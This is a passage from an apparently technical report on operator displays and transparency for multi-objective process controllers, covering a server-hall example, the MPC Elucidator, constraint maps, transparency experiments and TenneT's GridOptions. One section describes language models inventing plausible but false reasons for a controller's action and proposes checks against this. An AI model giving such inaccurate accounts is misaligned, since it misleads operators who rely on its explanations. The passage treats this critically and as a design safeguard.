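5. **Return to the default.** At the end of the shift, λ goes back to 1 unless the next operator renews the change. Because the return is a change too, that operator should see a preview of it first.

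The 2 °C limit itself is not on the slider, because only the owner should be able to move it.

### Tuning for the moment

Operators under pressure may adjust the controller to fix an immediate problem. For example, someone complains about the heat, the operator raises λ to 2, and the complaints stop. The hall with the limit then costs 1.50 euros more an hour, which adds up to 12 euros over an eight-hour shift, or more than 13,000 euros a year if nobody changes the setting back. The return to the default prevents most of this loss, unless operators renew the change every shift out of habit.

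Removing the slider may not solve the problem, because operators may instead tighten the limits, as they did at Boder's refinery, or switch the controller off. A slider with a log at least records what they wanted. However, there should be no slider where nobody could undo the damage from a bad setting.

Changing the weights as conditions change can also be right. Koo and colleagues had a program choose new weights for the reservoir at every step, scoring each candidate by the same fixed set of penalties, and compared it with two fixed sets of weights. With 24-hour forecasts of one flood, the peak release and the highest water level were both lower than with either fixed set. With six-hour forecasts, the peak release was about a third lower, but the water rose 0.6 to 0.8 metres higher. The weights that scored best changed as the flood developed.

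Operators can work the same way if the preview includes the costs that arrive later. Suppose the hall is running at λ = 2 under the contract that charges 2 euros an hour for each point of discomfort, and a manager wants a lower electricity bill. Going back to λ = 1 would save 1.50 euros an hour in electricity but add 1.95 euros in penalties. If the preview showed only the electricity, the change would look like a saving, although it would lose 45 cents an hour overall.

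## Designing what the operator sees

Operators can use a preview, a multiplier or a comparison only if they can find it, read it and act on it while watching the rest of the plant. Control-room screens are already crowded, so designers should start from the questions operators ask rather than from the numbers the software can produce. Six questions cover most of what an operator wants to know about a controller with several goals:

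| Operator's question | Form | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| What is it pursuing? | One line of text naming the goals | Always visible |
| What is holding it back? | List of active limits | Always visible |
| What will it do next? | Trend that continues into the forecast, with limits drawn in | Always visible, with an alert if the forecast crosses a limit |
| Why this and not that? | One bar per objective, for each of two options | On request |
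| What can I change? | Slider with a preview | On request |
| What happened overnight? | Log of changes and a map of limits over time | After an event and at shift change |

The active limits are always visible because an operator who doesn't suspect that a limit is active won't open a page about limits. The comparison can stay hidden until requested, since an operator who wonders "Why not 1 °C?" already knows what to ask.

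The best way to display an answer depends on what kind of answer it is. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* reproduces a 1986 ranking of visual forms. For quantities, position on a scale ranks first and length second, while colour is near the bottom. For categories, colour ranks second. Quantities such as degrees and euros should therefore be shown on a trend or a bar, and colour should show only the state of a limit. An answer that contains a condition, such as "λ has no effect until it exceeds 1.25", needs to be written as a sentence.

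### The MPC Elucidator

Later designers have often returned to the MPC Elucidator, a display for operators of model predictive controllers (MPC) from the automation company Honeywell. Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began *The MPC elucidator* with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people must notice, remember and work out to do a job. The analysis found that the displays of the time, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively support operators in monitoring, diagnosing or controlling MPC.

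*Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, includes an example of the old screens. The page has about 30 entries for a single temperature in a refinery's catalyst regenerator. The temperature is 579.3, the controller predicts that it will settle at 581.36, and the upper limit is 600. Another entry, "LINEAR OBJ COEF -1.00", means that the controller is set to raise the temperature as far as it can. Something must be stopping it well short of 600, probably a limit on another variable, but the page doesn't show what. To find out, the operator would have to search the other variables' pages and a matrix of gains for 15 measurements and 10 adjustable inputs. Each gain is the amount a measurement eventually changes when an input changes by one unit.

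*Multivariable Process Matrix Display and Methods Regarding Same* (2001), a patent application that appears to describe the same redesign, explains why such screens are hard to use. Operators have to compare each value with its limits in their heads. Trend plots take up so much room that people look at them one after another. The gain matrix is used mainly by engineers. Changing a limit requires a separate screen or table.

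The redesign puts three areas on one screen. The first is an overview for monitoring and shift changes. It shows whether the controller is optimising or dealing with limits, the shape of each variable's recent trend, a list of critical variables and a plot of the total score. The second area, for diagnosis, shows the gain matrix with a small gauge next to each variable, so the operator can see how two variables are linked and how close each is to its limits. The third has a larger gauge, where the operator can drag a marker to move a limit, and a log of earlier changes.

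The gauges can show both the limits the operator has set and the hard limits set by engineers. MIT OpenCourseWare lists the symbols, which show whether the controller is maximising a variable, minimising it or returning it to a resting value. With these symbols, operators no longer need to know what a coefficient of −1.00 means. The gauges would also have helped at Boder's refinery, where operators had gradually tightened almost every limit, by showing the gap between the operators' limits and the engineers' limits.

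The patent application also describes an indicator that compares the number of inputs still free to move with the number of measurements at a set point or limit. If three inputs are free and five measurements need holding, the controller can't hold them all. An operator can understand this warning without knowing optimisation theory.

The design is much better at showing what limits the controller than at showing how much of one objective it trades for another. The symbols show only a direction, and a plot of the total score can't show which objective got worse.

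In their design case study, Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can greatly reduce the complexity of working with advanced automation and help people understand it. Elnawawi (2020), in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control*, adds that the designers consulted end users extensively. This is good evidence that the display addressed real problems, but only a controlled comparison could show whether operators find causes faster with it or make fewer harmful changes. Such comparisons are feasible, since Vargas recruited 48 experienced control-room operators for a thesis comparing three overview displays. The Elucidator's designers also acknowledged that people may find some symbols hard to decode and that one picture may not suit so many relationships.

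Elnawawi heard from people in the industry that plants had adopted the Elucidator less widely than expected. According to *Visualizing Industrial Multivariable Control Constraints In Operations* (2010), refineries commonly used simple dedicated graphics to show which limits were restricting the plant, but these made it hard to see how several limits interacted. In *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (2023), Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues still complain of "awkward, static, tabular views".

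### A map of limits over time

Elnawawi's work concerns a controller with 108 variables at a refinery in Burnaby, Canada. Plotting each variable's measurement, target and two limits takes more than 400 lines.

The 2020 prototype turns the gain matrix into a coloured grid. Users can sort it by any variable and click on a cell to see the trends of its two variables. When the colours represented the size of the gains, a few very large values made the rest look alike, so Elnawawi settled on green for positive, red for negative and white for zero. This makes the grid easy to read, but large and small gains of the same sign now look the same, and an operator can't judge a trade-off without knowing their sizes.

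A second tab shows which variables are at a limit. Elnawawi and colleagues developed it into the dynamic constraint map, which has a row for each variable and a column for each point in time. Colours show whether each variable was free, at its upper or lower limit, or out of service, or whether the controller had stopped enforcing its limits.

In one case, the controller repeatedly lowered the temperature at the outlet of the riser (the chamber where hot catalyst cracks the oil), which it normally keeps at its upper limit. The map showed that this happened whenever the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator was at its limit. The controller had been adjusting that difference to maintain a second pressure difference, across a valve, that keeps oil from flowing backwards and possibly causing an explosion. Once it could no longer do this, it could lower either the riser temperature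 or the feed rate, and it chose the temperature because of the costs engineers had entered during design.

The operator can see from the map that a limit forced the controller to make a trade-off, but not why it lowered the riser temperature instead of cutting feed. To explain that choice, the display would need a line such as "Riser temperature reduced to protect valve pressure. Cutting feed would cost more", with the two costs next to it.

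In another case, the refinery's feed rate suddenly dropped. Elnawawi and colleagues hid every row that had not changed colour, which left about 30 of the 108 variables, and traced the drop to a pressure surge in a downstream column. They say this search takes a few minutes with these tools.

This filter can hide one of the faults the researchers most want to find. Staff sometimes tighten a limit because of a faulty instrument or unusual conditions, and forget to restore it days or weeks later. The controller then has one option fewer and may cut the feed instead. If the variable sits at its tightened limit throughout the period on the map, its row never changes colour, so the filter removes it. Elnawawi and colleagues advise checking the hidden variables later, but marking every limit that differs from its normal value, along with how long ago it changed, would be safer. *Steady-State Analysis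 of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025) similarly compares the limits of an ideal controller with those that operators actually applied, for a 47-variable controller at a Slovnaft refinery.

The prototype's colours could also mislead. Red means a negative gain on one tab and an upper limit on the other. The feed rate should usually be at its upper limit, so it appears red when nothing is wrong. The later map uses dark blue for upper limits and reserves red for limits the controller has given up, which is closer to what operators expect from red, but red still means a negative gain in the matrix.

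Elnawawi and colleagues collected informal feedback from plant engineers but did no formal usability study. Both investigations relied on people who knew the process well. The map therefore seems better suited to an engineer examining an event afterwards than to an operator responding to one as it happens.

### Goals, reasons and projected outcomes

The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, is a well-known scheme for deciding what a display should contain. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) summarises its three levels, which build on each other. For the hall with λ = 1 and the 2 °C limit, they could look like this:

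| Level | Content | Server hall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and intent | Keep cost and heat down, and never exceed 2 °C above target |
| 2 | Reasons | The 2 °C limit is active |
| 3 | Projected outcomes | The hall will stay at 2 °C above target, at 6 euros an hour |

Objectives clearly belong to level 1, but exchange rates are harder to place. "At most 1.60 euros for another degree" is a goal when the owner approves it and a reason when it is used to explain the temperature. A rejected alternative, such as "1 °C would cost 2 euros an hour more", is both a reason and a projected outcome.

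The 2024 study had to make similar choices. Its participants picked unmanned vehicles for missions, using percentage weights for travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. The study treated information about these weights as level 1. It also noted that the software's confidence in its advice overlaps with level 3, but treated confidence as separate from transparency.

Skraaning and colleagues found such inconsistencies across the interfaces built to test the model. Some interfaces showed information at the wrong level or repeated it at several levels. Even researchers at the laboratory that developed the model applied it differently in their interfaces. Skraaning and colleagues also consider the model's conceptual foundations weak, its content ambiguous and its experimental support unconvincing.

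The levels are still useful as a checklist, because a screen that shows no goals or no forecast probably lacks something the operator needs. But they make a poor specification, because a supplier who promises "level 3 transparency" has not said whether the operator will see exchange rates, active limits or alternatives. A buyer should instead list the questions that operators must be able to answer from the screen, including "What can I change?", which none of the three levels covers.

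### Text from a language model

Operators don't always phrase their questions the way designers expect. A language model can identify "Why is it so warm in here when power is cheap?" as a question about the limit. But it can also pick the wrong type of analysis, as GPT-4.1 occasionally did in Kim and colleagues' test, and the operator then gets correct numbers for a different question. The screen should therefore show how the software interpreted the question, for example "Comparing 2 °C with the temperature the controller would choose without the limit".

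Letting a language model write the answer is riskier, because it can give a reason that played no part in the controller's decision. If the operator of the hall with λ = 1.25 and no limit asks why it is 2 °C above target, a language model trained on text about data centres might reply, "The hall is kept to 2 °C above target to protect the servers' warranty." The temperature is right and the reason is plausible, but this hall has no warranty limit. An operator who believed the answer would be surprised when the hall got warmer after a price rise.

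Naagarajan and colleagues' greenhouse explanation made a similar error by presenting a preference as a safety limit. Their results also suggest that a language model can do more than rephrase its input. GPT-4o's texts matched the experts' answers much more often than the fixed template's did, so GPT-4o must have named a different first cause from the template in at least a dozen of the 67 cases. It may have corrected a poor ranking by the program, or it may have guessed what an expert would find plausible. An operator can't tell which happened from reading the text, even if the texts score highly against experts' answers.

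One safeguard is to link every sentence to the value or record behind it:

| Sentence | Link |
|---|---|
| "The 2 °C limit is holding the temperature." | Solution without the limit: 2.5 °C |
| "Without it, cooling would cost 1 euro an hour less." | 6 euros with the limit, 5 without |
| "The owner set the limit because of the servers' warranty." | Owner's record of the limit |

The last sentence gives the owner's reason, which isn't part of the controller, as the link shows. Software can block any sentence whose numbers don't match the log, but a sentence with correct numbers can still give a false reason, as in the hall without a limit. The software should therefore allow a sentence to name a limit as the cause only if solving the problem again without that limit changes the action. For a learned controller, the evidence would have to come from a simulator.

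Fixed templates are safer for alerts because they avoid the delay of several seconds that a language model can add, and operators learn to recognise their consistent wording. Templates can still be wrong if they don't cover every case. "The saving is not worth the extra heat" is a fair reply to "Why not 3 °C?" in the hall with λ = 1.25, but not in the hall with the limit. Designers need one template for limits and another for weights, and the solver's results should determine which one appears.

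Before installing a system that writes its own text, a buyer can test it with questions that contain a false assumption, such as "Did you keep the hall warm for the maintenance crew?" If the controller has no data about maintenance, the system should reply that it has none. The buyer should repeat this test whenever the supplier changes the language model.

### One screen for the server hall

For the hall with λ = 1, the 2 °C limit and cooling at 2 euros a degree, the screen might look like this:

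| Part of the screen | Content | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Top line | "Keeping cost and heat down. Held at the 2 °C limit." | Always visible |
| Centre | Trend of the temperature over the past four hours and the forecast for the next two, with the limit as a line | Always visible |
| Right | Cost per hour: 6.00 euros expected, 6.05 metered | Always visible |
| Below the trend | "Active limit: 2 °C above target, set by the owner." A click adds: "Without it, 0.5 °C warmer and 1 euro an hour less." | Always visible, with details on request |
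| Bottom left | Slider for λ, shaded up to 1.25, with a preview | On request |
| Bottom right | Bars comparing 2 °C with an alternative: 6 and 8 euros an hour for 1 °C | On request |
| Footer | "06:00: λ returned from 1.2 to 1 at end of shift" | Always visible |

The two costs appear side by side because they come from different sources, so a gap between them can reveal a faulty temperature sensor even when the trend looks normal.

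The screen leaves out the total score of 7.6 and the multiplier of 0.4 because an operator can't act on either number. Both belong in the engineer's log.

If the price of cooling falls to 1.20 euros a degree, the hall cools to 1.5 °C above target and the expected cost drops to 4.20 euros an hour. The top line changes to "Keeping cost and heat down. No limit active", and the shaded part of the slider shrinks to end at 0.75. If an operator moves the slider from 1 to 1.2, the preview now shows the hall getting 0.25 °C cooler for 30 cents an hour more.

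Suppose a cooling unit then fails, and the others can cool the hall only to 2.5 °C above target. A message generated from a template appears at the top of the screen: "Cooling unit 2 has stopped. The hall will pass its 2 °C limit in 20 minutes and level off at 2.5 °C. Move work to another hall." The slider turns grey because changing the weight can't add cooling capacity.

The alert should also show how serious half a degree over the limit is. Elnawawi describes a method from the process industry in which operators, engineers and managers agree how far beyond each limit a measurement must go to cause a crisis. If they chose 4 °C above target for the hall, the alert could add that 2.5 °C is a quarter of the way from the limit to a crisis. When several limits are in danger at once, the operator could use these fractions to decide which to deal with first.

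## Testing what operators do with an explanation

The screen for the server hall may look sensible to its designers without helping operators catch bad decisions. To find out whether it helps, testers have to compare operators who have the screen with operators who don't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value this way, as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it. But accuracy isn't the only outcome that matters, and a display can improve one outcome while making another worse.

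### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it | In the hall with λ = 1 and the 2 °C limit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Ask why the controller acted and compare the answer with the solver's results | "Why 2 °C?" Because of the limit, not the weight |
| Prediction | Describe a new situation and ask what the controller will do | If cooling drops to 1.20 euros a degree, the hall will cool to 1.5 °C |
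| Correct acceptance | Share of good decisions that the operator leaves alone | Leaves the hall at 2 °C when cooling gets more expensive |
| Correct rejection | Share of bad decisions that the operator overrides or reports | Reports that the weight no longer fits the contract |
| Time | Seconds from the event to the right response | Moves work to another hall before the temperature passes the limit |
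| Workload | Ratings of effort, or performance on a second task | Still notices alarms from the rest of the building |
| Situation awareness | Pause the simulation, hide the screens and ask questions | Knows how warm the hall is and where it is heading |
| Trust | Questionnaire, compared with how reliable the controller is | Trusts the controller less once its sensor has drifted |

Understanding and prediction need separate tests, because explanations improved the first but not consistently the second in Anderson and colleagues' game.

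Situation awareness is hard to measure. One common technique pauses the simulation and asks factual questions, while another asks people to rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) review 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, including one that used both techniques. In that experiment, transparency improved people's scores on the questions but not their self-ratings. The reviewers suspect that such ratings reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

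### The display that everyone agrees with

Suppose an operator judges 20 of a controller's decisions, of which 15 are good and 5 are bad. The operator does this with no explanations, with a helpful display, and with a display that is merely persuasive:

| Display | Good decisions accepted | Bad decisions rejected | Right in total | Agreed with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
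| Helpful | 14 | 4 | 18 | 15 |
| Persuasive | 15 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The persuasive display produces the most agreement and would probably produce the most trust, but the operator is right no more often than with no display. The controller is right 15 times out of 20, so anyone who accepts everything is also right 15 times. The helpful display lowers agreement from 18 to 15, which a supplier who tracks only acceptance would record as a failure.

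Researchers often separate the two effects with a pair of numbers from signal detection theory. If H is the share of good decisions the operator accepts and F the share of bad ones, then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well the operator tells good decisions from bad ones, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. Without a display, d′ is 0.66 and c is −1.17. The helpful display raises d′ to 2.34 and moves c to −0.33. The persuasive one leaves d′ at about 0.55 and pushes c to −1.56. (The formula can't handle shares of exactly 1, so the last two figures use the usual correction, which counts half a case as an error.)

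Even accuracy can be a misleading measure when bad decisions are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 decisions are bad, an operator who accepts every decision is right 990 times. A second operator who rejects 8 of the bad decisions and 20 of the good ones is right only 978 times, but is still the better supervisor if a bad decision does more than 2.5 times as much damage as an unnecessary override.

Testers also need to check what the operator does after rejecting a decision. Suppose an operator notices that λ = 1 no longer fits the contract's penalty of 2 euros per point, and turns the cooling to full power. The operator is right to reject the trade-off, but energy and penalties then come to 10 euros an hour, compared with 9.20 euros if the operator had done nothing.

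### Control rooms and ships

The most realistic experiments come from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of them, run with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete plant. Two dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to each component on the crew's displays and announced some of it aloud.

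According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with the component-level displays responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the process and reported less workload. Spoken messages that explained why equipment had failed improved the crews' ratings of their own awareness, but messages that only named the failed equipment did not.

In the remaining experiment, automation carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when it stopped. Two extra displays listed the current step, any alerts, and past and upcoming actions. Crews with these displays did no better at reaching the plant's goals, and their awareness and workload were no different, but they detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn developers not to assume that the benefits extend to automation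 that takes over the operator's role.

The automation was given a bigger job at the same time as the information about it moved from the component displays to separate screens. Crews may have watched the automation's displays instead of the plant, but the experiments can't show which change mattered. A model predictive controller's job falls somewhere between the smaller and bigger jobs, since it moves many valves at once but doesn't work through a procedure. Until someone tests such a controller, designers have better evidence for marking an active limit on the temperature trend than for building a separate page about the controller.

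Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested another group of professionals, ship navigators, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The 16 traffic situations varied in complexity, and four levels of transparency determined how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs.

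More transparency improved navigators' awareness without raising their workload, and it kept their understanding of the system's reasoning from getting worse in complex traffic. But when the display showed the reasoning, navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do, so the researchers advise caution where time is short. Navigators only had to interpret the system, not decide whether to overrule it.

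The preparation may have contributed to the good result. According to the record of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the work began with observations and interviews of 11 navigators, and five navigators helped design the displays. Results at sea are mixed, however. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that extra layers of information did not improve every level of awareness, and noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. Their participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next.

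### Choosing between two vehicles

A series of experiments with uninhabited vehicles comes closer to the trade-offs a controller makes. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds in each mission to choose between two vehicles, using the weights for time, fuel and risk of discovery. Rain and other conditions on the route could change a vehicle's scores. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time.

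With low transparency, students saw the weights and the recommendation. With high transparency, they also saw which vehicle the software considered better on each objective, and bars showing how it had calculated each score. With this added information, they accepted more good recommendations, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. They were no better at rejecting bad recommendations, even though the bars contained the evidence. For example, if the software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing above the bar.

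Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found the same pattern. Higher transparency raised correct acceptances from 88 to 94 percent and had no clear effect on correct rejections. In the 20-case example, that would mean accepting about one more good decision and catching no more bad ones. Such a gain can raise sensitivity (d′), so a report that gives only d′ can hide that operators still miss as many bad decisions.

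Warnings to be careful don't seem to solve this. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), transparency again improved accuracy and speed. Some participants also got a message to take their time and check the display whenever their trust was poorly calibrated, but it did not improve their accuracy. Statements of the software's confidence in the 2024 study brought no benefit over all missions either. When the software reported being only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

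In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which participants could sometimes choose how transparent the automation was. When the researchers set the level, high transparency made decisions faster but not more accurate. Letting participants choose the level did not improve accuracy either. When they could choose, participants asked for high transparency on 41 percent of missions. They did so more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

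This matters for the server hall's screen, which compares options only on request. Operators may well respond more strongly to the risk of damaging a plant than to a small bonus. But a designer can't count on that, so it would be safer for the comparison to open automatically when a decision is hard to undo.

### When more information made things worse

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and balance fuel between tanks, all at once. When software estimated that an aviator's workload was too high, it either took over one of the tasks or suggested doing so. The display either showed or hid the software's state and reasons. Every aviator worked under all four combinations.

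The transparent display increased aviators' workload, which the researchers had expected it to reduce. Aviators also became worse at monitoring the warning lights, managing several tasks at once, understanding the situation and anticipating what came next. Transparency did not significantly raise trust, but asking aviators before a takeover did. The best overall results came when the system hid its reasons and asked for consent.

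The simulation was simple, and the aviators always had another task to do, whereas a control-room operator on a quiet night may have hours to read a display. The result is therefore most relevant to emergencies. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanations by default and offering them on demand or in selected phases of a flight. But Tatasciore and colleagues' results suggest that people don't necessarily ask for explanations when the stakes are high.

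### Two analyses that seem to disagree

In 2023, Sargent, Walter and Wickens published a favourable meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 81 studies. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, reports its main results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to the spread between people or trials. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

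| Effect of more transparency on | All tasks | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

A reduction in errors of 0.99 is very large, but transparency helped less when operators needed to catch the controller's mistakes. When the automation failed, transparency reduced errors less than half as much as in routine operation and increased dependence about four times as much.

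In the same year, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) reached a much more cautious result. Of 46 eligible experiments, 30 had measured task performance, and ten of the studies allowed the same simple comparison between a display with one additional type of information and the same display without it. From these ten, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* (Rajabiyazdi) could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

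This does not rule out an average effect, because ten studies with scattered results leave a wide margin of uncertainty that may include both no effect and a useful one. The two analyses also differ in what they covered. Sargent and colleagues included many ways of introducing or increasing transparency, and a display that adds goals, reasons and forecasts together may help more than one that adds a single item. Their figure of −0.99 is for errors, whereas "task performance" can also cover speed.

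Differences between tasks and participants probably matter too, but there are too few studies to tell. Rajabiyazdi sorted the ten studies by how many tasks people did at once, which gave groups of two, two and six, and by the skill required, which gave groups of one, one and eight. In the wider literature, the experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues mostly don't resemble work in a control room. At least 12 of the 17 used people who were not experts, mostly students or local residents, and in another two the participants counted as experts because they were car drivers. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Even so, only two of the experiments found that transparency increased workload.

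The automation's reliability may also affect how much an explanation helps. Short had 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another decide whether to close a school because of snow, using forecasts that were 70 or 90 percent reliable. Showing the underlying data tended to help most with the less reliable forecasts. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, more transparency removed people's reluctance to accept good advice from unreliable software. But with the fuller display, they rejected less of the bad advice when the software was usually right. A plant controller that makes a bad trade-off once a month is more reliable than any of these systems, so experiments with frequent errors may overstate how well operators will catch its mistakes.

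Whether an explanation helps may depend more on what it reveals than on any of these factors. *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-examined two experiments on judging texts. All three types of explanation helped people spot deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little that people couldn't already see. Rajabiyazdi gave 24 chemical engineering students the reasons behind a program's diagnosis of pumps, valves and other hydraulic parts, as a chart of the most important measurements, as decision rules or as both, and similarly found no evidence of a benefit on any measure. Telling the hall's operator that the temperature is 2 °C wouldn't help either, since the thermometer already shows it, but the operator can't know that a limit is responsible unless the display includes it.

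Publication bias may also have inflated the favourable figures, because experiments that find no benefit are less likely to be published. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this in 2023. Tatasciore and colleagues planned their experiments around an effect on accuracy of 0.43, based on their earlier work, but found none. Their combined analysis of all their vehicle experiments still shows a benefit. A buyer should expect a modest improvement at best. Because results vary so much between systems, the buyer should test the particular display instead of relying on an average.

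### How few of these experiments involve a trade-off

Of the experiments described individually here, only those with uninhabited vehicles asked people to judge a weighted trade-off between objectives. A few others in the 17-experiment review had agents propose plans based on several criteria, such as speed and fuel. The nuclear, maritime and Army experiments showed operators what the automation was doing and why, but not how much of one goal it was giving up for another.

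Even the vehicle experiments don't show whether displaying the weights helps, because participants in both *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and Tatasciore and colleagues' study saw them at every level of transparency. The weights were also always correct, and the software gave bad advice only when it had overlooked or miscalculated a condition on the route. Participants never had to notice that the weights were wrong, as an operator must when a contract changes. Sukkerd and colleagues did test this with their robot plans, but not with trained operators.

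The rest of the evidence applies here mainly as advice on design and testing. Information next to the relevant measurement seems to work better than information on a separate screen, reasons take time to read, and people readily accept a display that looks thorough. None of these experiments shows how much an exchange rate or a multiplier would improve an operator's decisions.

### A test for the server hall

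A plant can close part of that gap by testing its own display in a simulator, with its own operators:

1. **Find out what operators miss without the display.** *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends piloting without explanations and then choosing those that supply what people lack. If operators already recognise an active limit from the trend, a message about it will add nothing.
2. **Form two groups of trained operators.** One uses the existing screen and the other the new one. Both get equally long training on the controller, its goals and the current contract, so that any difference comes from the display. Operators should not switch from the new screen to the old one halfway through, because they would take what they had learned with them.
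3. **Plant bad trade-offs among good ones.** Some of the good decisions should look wrong, to catch operators who simply reject anything unusual.
4. **Recreate the pressure of a shift.** The controller acts every five minutes, the phone rings and alarms arrive from other equipment. Operators shouldn't know how many bad decisions to expect.
5. **Set the pass mark in advance.** It should require more correct rejections, and state how many additional good decisions operators may reject and how much longer they may take. Testers should also record what each intervention costs or saves in euros.

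For the hall with λ = 1 and the 2 °C limit, the planted cases could include these:

| Situation | What the controller does | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The contract now charges 2 euros per point of discomfort, but λ is still 1 | Stays at 2 °C | Ask for λ = 2, which saves 45 cents an hour overall |
| A software update contains the Fahrenheit mistake | Cools to 0.77 °C for 8.46 euros an hour | Report the fault |
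| Somebody tightened the limit to 1 °C for a test and forgot it | Cools to 1 °C for 8 euros an hour | Ask the owner to restore the limit |
| Cooling drops to 1.20 euros a degree | Cools to 1.5 °C, although nobody asked for it | Accept |
| Cooling rises to 3 euros a degree | Stays at 2 °C, although the bill rises to 9 euros an hour | Accept |

Keeping the bad cases rare makes the test realistic, but it also means the test needs more operators. If each group has 20 operators and each operator meets two bad trade-offs, each group has 40 chances to catch one. An increase from 8 catches in one group to 20 in the other would be convincing, because it is a rise of 30 percentage points and the uncertainty in the difference is about 20. An increase from 8 to 12 could easily be chance. Small plants may have to pool their results with other plants that use the same controller.

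The last step is to repeat the test with new cases after the operators have used the display for several weeks. The students in the 2024 vehicle study spent only two hours on it, including training, and people may read a new panel carefully for two hours but ignore it a month later. The repeat test should include a session with the display switched off. If operators catch fewer bad trade-offs without it than they did in the pilot, they have come to depend on it, and the plant needs a plan for when the display fails.

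## Assessing transparency in systems already running

Many controllers are already running, and an owner or regulator has to judge them from their records, their screens and the people on shift. By contrast, a plant can test a new display in a simulator before relying on it.

An assessor should look for different things depending on how much the software decides. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements for power grids, railways and air traffic. In the first, operators carry out every action with the software's help. In the second, people and software both decide and act. In the third, the software runs whole functions alone while people direct it and step in when something fails. If the software only advises, an assessor should mainly check whether it offers the right options,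 but if it acts alone, people must be able to find out afterwards why it acted.

### GridOptions: plans for the next day

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. When its operators expect an overloaded line, they can pay power plants to change their output or reroute the current by opening and closing switches in substations. Switching is much cheaper, but there are too many combinations to try by hand. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a program that searches these combinations for a part of the grid with nine controllable substations. According to the review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the program was the first decision-support tool for such switching to reach control rooms.

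A plan sets the layout of the substations for every hour of the next day. The program tries to keep five quantities low:

- the highest load on any line while all equipment works
- the highest load on any line after a single failure
- the number of times the layout changes during the day
- the number of open couplers, the switches that join two conductors inside a substation
- the amount of switching needed to get from one layout to the next

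It searches for plans in six steps:

1. It calculates the line loads for every permitted layout and hour, using simplified physics.
2. It keeps the layouts that stay within the limits for long stretches.
3. It draws many random sets of weights and finds the few plans with the lowest weighted sum for each set.
4. It adds plans that keep a single layout all day.
5. It groups the plans by the substations they switch. From each group it takes the best plan for each objective, the best on average and a few with the fewest changes, which usually leaves 20 to 30 plans.
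6. It checks these plans with the more exact calculation that the control room uses.

Keeping several plans for each set of weights can preserve options that a weighted sum never ranks first. In the plant with three operating modes, the middle mode never comes first at any weight. With a weight of 0.7 on cost, the sums are 3, 6 and 7, and the middle mode comes second, so a list of the best two would include it. The grouping also helps, because it can keep two plans with similar loads if they switch different substations. An operator who knows that a crew is working in one of those substations can then pick the other plan.

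Operators see a table that lists the highest loads for each plan and hour, along with the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above warning thresholds. Operators can view the default plan, which keeps all couplers closed, next to an alternative, and they can also look at the load on each line or a drawing of the switches. They don't need to know the weights, because they compare results in units they already use. Relatively simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

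However, the first version in the control room didn't search for new plans every day, because the full search took too long and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each evening. Viebahn and colleagues instead chose a fixed shortlist based on an analysis of past days. They intended to update it about once a month after discussing new plans with the operators. Each day the program only recalculated the loads for the plans on the list. This was a sensible compromise, but it meant that operators could see the trade-offs between the listed plans without knowing whether a better one existed for that day.

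### What a list of options can miss

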